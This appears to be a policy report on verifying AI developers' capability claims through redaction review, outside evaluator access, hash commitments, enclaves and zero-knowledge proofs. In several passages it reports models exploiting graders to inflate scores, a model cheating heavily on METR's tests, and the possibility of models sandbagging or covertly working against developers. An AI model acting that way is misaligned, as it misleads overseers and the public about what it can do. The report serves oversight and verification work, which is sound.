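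A justified redaction can still withhold information that readers need to assess a claim. Suppose a developer claims a large gain in computer use and publishes a catalogue of its training environments, but redacts the part on computer use as intellectual property. That part may be intellectual property, and disclosing it may cause commercial harm, but it is also the part most relevant to the claim. Readers should give the claim less weight until a reviewer has examined those environments and published a conclusion about them.

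The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have also cited operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little disadvantage. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

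These verdicts are fairly favourable, and METR disclosed the limits that came with them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the entire Opus 4.6 review but did not, even though METR criticised several of Anthropic's arguments. METR did rephrase one minor issue to reveal less about changes in the model's scale and training. METR (2026) also published its review of an earlier draft of the report and recommends that readers refer to that review, which gives its view of the report as first received.

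A more serious limitation is that METR judged only the passages Anthropic had removed from the report, not whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic shared privately. A developer that never writes down how its graders work has nothing to redact, so it would pass this check easily. To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a list of what a complete document should contain, such as the parts of a reward specification. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and it published the questions without the answers, which it was not able to share.

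### Graded release

A developer can release different parts of one disclosure to different people at different times, and it has four options for each part. It can make the material public by default, withholding it only if it gives a specific reason. It can delay release until a date or event that it names in advance. It can publish a summary in place of the original, once a reviewer has compared the two. Or it can give the material only to reviewers, who then publish whether it supports the claim. The table applies these options to the disclosures.

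| Disclosure | Public by default | Delayed | Summarised | Reviewers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward specification | Types of environment, with counts and weights, and the names of grading models | Code of retired environments, and flaws once someone has fixed them | Vendors' environments and proprietary training methods | Current grader code, learned reward models and rollouts |
| Evaluation suite | Number of items, scoring rules, harness and run settings | Items, graders and transcripts from retired tests | Tests of hazardous capabilities | Items still in use, and hazardous transcripts |
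| Hacking rates | Counts for attempts and passes, definitions, prompts and the detector's error rates | Descriptions of exploits that still work | Disputed cases that contain sensitive material | Full transcripts |
| Held-out results | Scores, number of items, margin of error, and who had access | Items, after the owner retires the set | How the difficulty compares with the public items | Items and answers still in use |

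Hacking rates and held-out scores need the least secrecy, and developers could publish both now without revealing a grader or a test item. The reward specification needs the most secrecy, but even there, readers would learn much more from the first column than from the two general paragraphs in OpenAI's Astra card.

Developers can easily abuse delays in disclosure. A developer that reuses its environments for every new model may never retire them, and one that keeps finding related flaws may never consider a repair finished. A fixed disclosure date, with a reviewer's agreement needed for any extension, would make this harder. Summaries also need to be checked by someone with the full list of environments, because a developer could accurately describe 20 of them and leave out the one that rewarded guessing credentials.

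In the invented example, the developer could publish the number of exploited passes for each model, its definition of an exploit and the detector's error rates. A reviewer bound by confidentiality would read the transcripts and confirm the counts, and the developer could describe the exploit after repairing the grader. Readers would then know that only about 4 of the 15 points came from solving more problems in the intended way, and competitors would not have seen the grader's code.

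## Access for outside evaluators

If a developer shows its graders, rollouts and transcripts only to reviewers, everyone else has to rely on what those reviewers can see and test. Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outsiders work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems. Most of them investigate whether models misbehave, and they deal with capability scores only indirectly.

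### What each kind of access can check

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Evaluation suite, held-out results and hacking rates, all in the evaluator's own runs | What happened in the developer's runs |
| Model without safeguards | The same, on tasks that the released model refuses | The same |
| Raw reasoning | Hacking rates, including exploits that the final answer hides | Exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention |
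| Weights and internal activity | Held-out results, by looking for signs that the model recognises a test or underperforms on purpose | Which tasks and graders shaped the model |
| Training checkpoints | Held-out results, by testing whether they rose along with the public score | Why the two diverged, if they did |
| Training rollouts | Hacking rates in training, and how the reward specification worked in practice | Grader flaws that the model has not yet found |
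| Grader code and environments | Reward specification and, for test graders, the evaluation suite | Whether the model exploited the flaws |
| Staff interviews | How the developer chose its checkpoint and which run to report | Anything staff don't know or won't discuss |

An evaluator with only the model interface and the developer's test can still check a lot. In the invented example, the evaluator could run the new model on the same 100 problems, read the transcripts and find about 12 exploited passes. It could also write 100 new problems with a stricter grader. Neither check requires the weights or the training data. But the evaluator would need the developer's records to find out whether the developer published its first run or the best of five.

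The interface also has to give evaluators access to the right version of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own testing confirmed a fix, but nobody outside the company had verified the fix.

Deeper access can give evaluators more precise results from fewer queries. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time, an evaluator who asks the question 100 times will estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the interface also returns log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, the evaluator can read off the 70% directly. This doesn't work for a coding task with hundreds of steps, because no single token's probability gives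 the success rate.

Evaluators can use checkpoints to find out when a gain appeared. If the public score jumps between two checkpoints and the held-out score does not, the evaluator knows which stretch of rollouts to read. The checkpoints have to be close together, because a model can learn an exploit within 100 steps, as the model in *Steering RL Training* did.

### Proposed levels and practices

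*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. It combines these into three levels, which Charnock and colleagues believe match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

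| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, and versions without safeguards | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, and general statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control over sampling, and log-probabilities | Also run settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days |
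| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom objective | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach. They base the levels on what developers have disclosed, so they may have missed access that developers granted privately.

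The levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a common worry is that an evaluator with poor access will miss something. They are less suited to checking capability claims, where the bigger worry is usually that the score is too high. Transcripts of the developer's own tests, which could reveal passes gained by exploiting the test, come only at AL3, together with gradients. None of the levels lists training graders, environments or rollouts. However, a developer can offer different levels of access to different things, so it could give an evaluator full transcripts and only an ordinary interface to the model.

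Evaluators also need enough time. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed, so they are unlikely to produce good held-out results. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other proposals are less specific about access. Charnock and colleagues say AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires enough technical access to assess whatever characteristics are being evaluated. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI defines four AI Assurance Levels and argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

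The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions are well supported, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessment could reveal that a developer reported the best of five runs, while a robustness assessment with a new grader could reveal that many passes were exploits. Ideally, an outsider verifying a capability gain would do both. The Forum suggests adjusting the timing and depth of an assessment to the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

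OpenAI published a playbook for third-party evaluations in May 2026. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI uses it to urge evaluators to report the tools, budgets and configurations behind their results, and to disclose how the harness affected those results. This is good advice for developers too, given the mismatched harnesses in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra four months later.

In June 2025, METR set out what companies should share about the risks of frontier models, and in July 2026 it set out what access outsiders might need to investigate a model's behaviour after an incident. In October 2026 it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR now begins some reports by stating whether the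 developer used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants developers to publish more of the evidence itself. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to check against. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether training simply taught a model to game the alignment benchmarks. Capability tests are more mature, but the doubt about gaming applies equally to them. An auditor's opinion is much easier to evaluate if other researchers can examine the same evidence.

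### Anthropic's three tiers

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to see information it cannot publish and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or certain details of the model's architecture that Anthropic can redact.

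| Tier | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic has to approve the report |
| Second | More information | The evaluator publishes without approval, and can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. It was still in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

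CNA doesn't list graders, environments or transcripts among the exclusions it reports. But METR's access is modelled on that of the risk assessment teams, so whether it can read the graders probably depends on whether those teams can. Even if it can, it might be unable to publish the details, because Anthropic considers training information commercially sensitive.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz quotes the terms:

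| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of interventions in training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Relevant checkpoints, rollouts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
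| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, one of them on training incentives. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work with broader access in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

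Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and can list the questions it could not assess. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

In his view, the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are brief, the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He still considers the work worthwhile.

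The evaluators' access is more promising for verifying capability claims than their assignments are. METR will have rollouts from both training and tests, which a reviewer needs to count the passes a model got by exploiting the grader. Any reward hacking METR finds while looking for misaligned behaviour could show that some scores from the run are too high. But its task is not to correct those scores, and it may have no reason to count the passes on any particular benchmark. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, which could mean looking at the same rewards that encourage a model to exploit a grader. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, not its capability tests.

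OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". That definition would cover assessing a claim that a model has become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, but probably not a claim that it has become better at ordinary data analysis.

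### Reviews that reached capability scores

METR (2025) reviewed the methods of experiments in which OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate how dangerous they could become. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about biology protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and re-ran all the models. OpenAI also explained why it had rejected the other recommendations, so METR could judge the reasons.

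When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI a list of questions, which it calls an assurance checklist. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. This review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A checklist takes little work and discloses very little, but the evaluator has to trust the answers unless it can check some of them against internal records.

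For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation under an informal understanding that it was checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

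These terms did not prevent METR from publishing its most awkward finding, that Sol cheated too much for METR to measure its time horizon reliably. An evaluator with similar access to another model could check for cheating in the same way, because evaluators can find exploits in their own transcripts without seeing the developer's.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence the public report disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted.

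### Claims about automated research

In the most thorough outside review of a capability claim, METR examined Anthropic's statements in two risk reports about how far its models can do, or speed up, AI research. METR then made its own estimate.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. Its evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR received additional non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim (METR, 2026). The survey was small, its wording and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

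METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. If it had used only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. A capability claim can therefore be correct even when the evidence offered for it would not have revealed an error.

By August, Anthropic had stated in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one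 indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the limit and how unsure Anthropic was about which side of the limit it fell on. Nobody could have known this without reading the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

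METR published that review on 5 November together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

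METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks. The main estimate compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate before:

| Estimate | Rate compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
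| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. These figures are not directly comparable with the factor in the August report, because METR's baseline is an earlier period when AI was already helping, while Anthropic's was research without AI.

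Access to unreleased models affected the estimates of acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued for a single jump and no lasting change in the rate.

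The estimate still depends on benchmark scores, so any passes that models got by exploiting the tests would carry over into the index. If models did this more often after October 2025, part of the measured acceleration would not be real. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. METR also says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders would need to know much more about how each company trains its models to tell which explanation is right.

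In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. If Anthropic had published only these polls, readers would have had no comparable measure to check them against.

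Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

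His second reason is serious, since METR is concerned that AI development is accelerating. But as a result, METR had much deeper access than it had for Sol, and the public can check less of its reasoning. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR is the evaluator in many of these cases, so its independence matters. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, so it doesn't need fees from developers, though it still needs their permission for access.

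METR's list of model evaluations marks each one as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The three evaluations without company involvement all tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to see a closed model's unreleased versions or raw reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which experts described to CNA as a concern. Anthropic sets some conditions, including that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. That rule guards against a financial interest in a good result, but it would not stop a developer from choosing the applicant it expects to be most lenient.

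A developer may also benefit from a result that sounds worrying. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list its shares. The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast was alarming for safety reasons, but possibly attractive to investors.

The evaluation teams are small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Others quoted in the article were more positive, and Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none.

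The numbers support his point about volume. METR's study of Anthropic took roughly 27 working weeks of staff time. One person would need longer than that to read all the attempts from three training steps of MiMo-V2.6, at a minute per attempt.

Staff interviews can partly make up for this, because an employee may know which ten transcripts are worth reading. But interviews only help if employees feel safe enough to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz paraphrases the company's stated reason as some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration, and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

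The three researchers argue that the terms OpenAI later gave its assessors are a retreat from Altman's pledge of employee-like access and make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access in the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

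Neither account shows whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, including how the company chose a checkpoint or which run it reported. Private interviews, as METR proposes, would help employees speak more freely. Apollo's terms offer less protection, because Apollo may need OpenAI's confirmation before publishing what an employee says.

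## Verifying a result without revealing the model or the test

Outsiders have to trust what embedded evaluators conclude, but cryptography and specialised hardware can replace part of that trust.

### Committing to graders before training

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

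A developer can use a hash to commit to a document without showing it. Suppose the developer in the invented example writes this plan before training:

```
Test: 100 problems, grader version 3
Checkpoint: best score on a separate set of problems
Runs: one, to be reported whatever the result
Random text: q7Lx0vTe...
```

1. The developer publishes the hash of the plan, say 7c1e..., with the date.
2. It trains the model, runs the test and announces a score of 80.
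3. It gives the plan to a reviewer, who computes the hash again. If the result is 7c1e..., this is the original plan. If the developer has changed "one" to "best of five", the reviewer gets a different hash.

Without the random text, an outsider could guess such a short plan by hashing every likely version and looking for a match.

A developer with thousands of environments can build a Merkle tree by hashing each one, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To reveal one environment out of 1,024, the developer hands over its code and ten other hashes, which the reviewer can use to recompute the final hash. The reviewer could draw a random sample of environments after the developer has committed to all of them, and the developer could not swap in cleaner code.

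A test owner can also protect the answers. *Hashmarks* (2023), for example, proposes a protocol of the same name for testing models in sensitive fields without exposing unnecessary details about the correct answers.

Commitments don't show whether a grader is good. The `median` grader would match its hash despite its flaw. A developer could also commit to twenty plans and later reveal only the most flattering one, so the reviewer needs a complete list of commitments. Because developers repair graders during training, that list has to include every new version.

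A hashed record can still be false. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of security tests for AI agents, reports that two reviewers agreed on all 96 requests they examined. The review records are hash-locked, but readers still have to trust the study's statement that the reviewers worked independently and without AI.

### How protected hardware works

With a commitment, somebody eventually has to see the contents. Confidential computing lets a model and a test meet inside a secure enclave, a protected environment that even the owner of the computer cannot look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

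- The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
- When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
- The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. This signed statement is the attestation.
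- Each user supplies a fresh random number for the attestation, to rule out an old copy, and compares the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. Only then do they upload any data.

Comparing hashes is only useful if users know which program a hash belongs to. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program, check the attestation and upload their balances. The program outputs only the answer.

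Testing a model is harder because the developer's code and the evaluator's code may both contain secrets. The proposed solution lets each side redact parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can therefore approve code without reading all of it.

This approach still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break these guarantees. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Attestation also doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that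 existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. This is a bigger problem for verifying a treaty than for verifying a company's coding score.

### The August 2026 double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a test in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of Google's 2.5 family.

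| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs it, on Google's own cloud |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium | Prompts from the reserve set of its safety benchmark AILuminate, which no model had ever processed |
| AVERI | Encryption of the MLCommons prompts, and grading of the responses |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | A separate evaluation with its own private prompts, about harmful content in Singapore's context |
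| OpenMined, a nonprofit | PySyft, the software for submitting, approving and running code |

An earlier trial did not protect any real secrets because it used public material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran it in 2024 with the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps:

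1. The developer gathers the model and its code, the evaluator gathers the test and its code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
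5. They upload their real code, the model and the test.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, including any permitted redactions, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever parties they agreed on.

The pilot used an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor with encrypted memory. The attested software included PySyft and Google's libraries for running Gemini. AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons.

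AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses, so the attestation covered the software that produced them, not the grading. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score. The pilot therefore tested the method but gave the public no result to check.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 measurements rather than the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. They also list several ways in which the pilot fell short of the design:

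- Gemini still relied on proprietary code, because replacing it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Its source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build requires private signing keys.
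- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google for part of the check.

These shortfalls matter more in combination. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but here that company was Google, which also owned the model and was not supposed to see the prompts. There is no sign that Google looked at them, but the claim by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the technical report supports. An independent cloud and an independent verifier would support the claim considerably better.

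The model also fit on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected machines as the next milestone because the largest models need many processors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. It relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The person checking it doesn't have to repeat the computation, because some results are much easier to check than to produce.

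For example, suppose a developer claims to have multiplied two matrices, *A* and *B*, and reports the product *C*:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *C* = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry of *C* should be 50. The checker can find the error by picking a random vector, such as *r* = (2, 3), and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, without multiplying *A* by *B* again. Here *A*(*Br*) is (104, 236) and *Cr* is (104, 239), so the claim is false. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. A language model's computation is mostly matrix multiplication.

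This check still reveals the matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the weights and then hides the values used in the checks, so the checker learns only whether the claim holds.

Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. The company running the model publishes a commitment to the weights and can then produce a proof for each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check that the reply came from that model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its costs. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes another prototype, which handles longer texts but doesn't hide the weights.

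| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second, for a text of 4,096 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
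| Size of one proof | 19 MB, for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB, for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |

The two overhead ratios have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Overhead has still fallen greatly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

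At FlashProve's speed, proving the answers to 500 short questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes on one processor. Checking the proofs one after another would take under two and a half hours. These estimates don't apply to coding tests, where attempts can be about 100 times FlashProve's length limit, as they were in MiMo-V2.6's training.

Both prototypes also prove the output of a modified model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in ordinary models can vary from run to run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the modified Llama model's top choice at every position. The effect on scores may be small, since Solberg found that modified versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the knowledge test MMLU. But a developer should report the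 modified model's score, because that is the model the proof covers.

Song proposes to avoid this problem by checking random samples of the ordinary model's calculations. If at least half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 independent random checks all miss it is at most (1/2)^105. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work in every response and still pass. The method may catch a company that serves a much cheaper model, but it is too lenient to confirm a 4-point gain.

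*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that opens only a path through the network. Checking a proof takes about 12 milliseconds, but each one reveals some of the model's weights, so the method suits open models better than closed ones.

### What a proven score means

Suppose the new model in the invented example takes its entire test in an enclave that also runs the grader. The attestation, together with hashes of the weights and the problems, could establish that this grader gave this model a score of 80 on these 100 problems. The score would still include the 12 passes the model got by an exploit.

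Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could shut down if a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox. This might stop some attacks, but they describe the chip as hashing the software when it loads. A solution that replaced `run_tests` inside the running `median` grader would leave those hashes unchanged. The evaluator therefore still has to read transcripts, and the parties should agree in advance that the enclave will release them to the evaluator.

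A proof of one run also doesn't show how many other runs there were. The developer could commit to a single run, and the evaluator could require the result of every run the enclave completes.

The tested model may not be the one customers use. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* mentions that a company could secretly use a more expensive model to inflate its performance figures. To rule this out, the company would have to prove that the model it serves has the same weights as the model it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running both models in enclaves and comparing their code and weights. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs benchmarks in enclaves and aims to let users verify that they are talking to a compliant model.

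Anthropic suggests a similar use for FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), but UA.News reports that neither Anthropic nor any other developer currently plans to deploy it. Even if one did, the system prompt and run settings would also have to match.

### Training graders and hacking rates

Developers and evaluators could apply the same techniques to the rest of the evidence behind a capability claim, but much of this is still only an idea.

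| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Committing to graders and test plans | Possible with standard tools, but a proposal for training graders |
| Running a private test on a private model | Piloted in August 2026 with one small model |
| Giving auditors limited access to a model's internal activity inside an enclave | A design by the think tank Pour Demain, which Tinfoil (2026), an enclave provider, describes |
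| Proving which model wrote a reply | Research prototypes |
| Measuring hacking rates on private transcripts | Proposal |
| Proving which graders shaped a model | Proposal, with early prototypes for proving parts of training |

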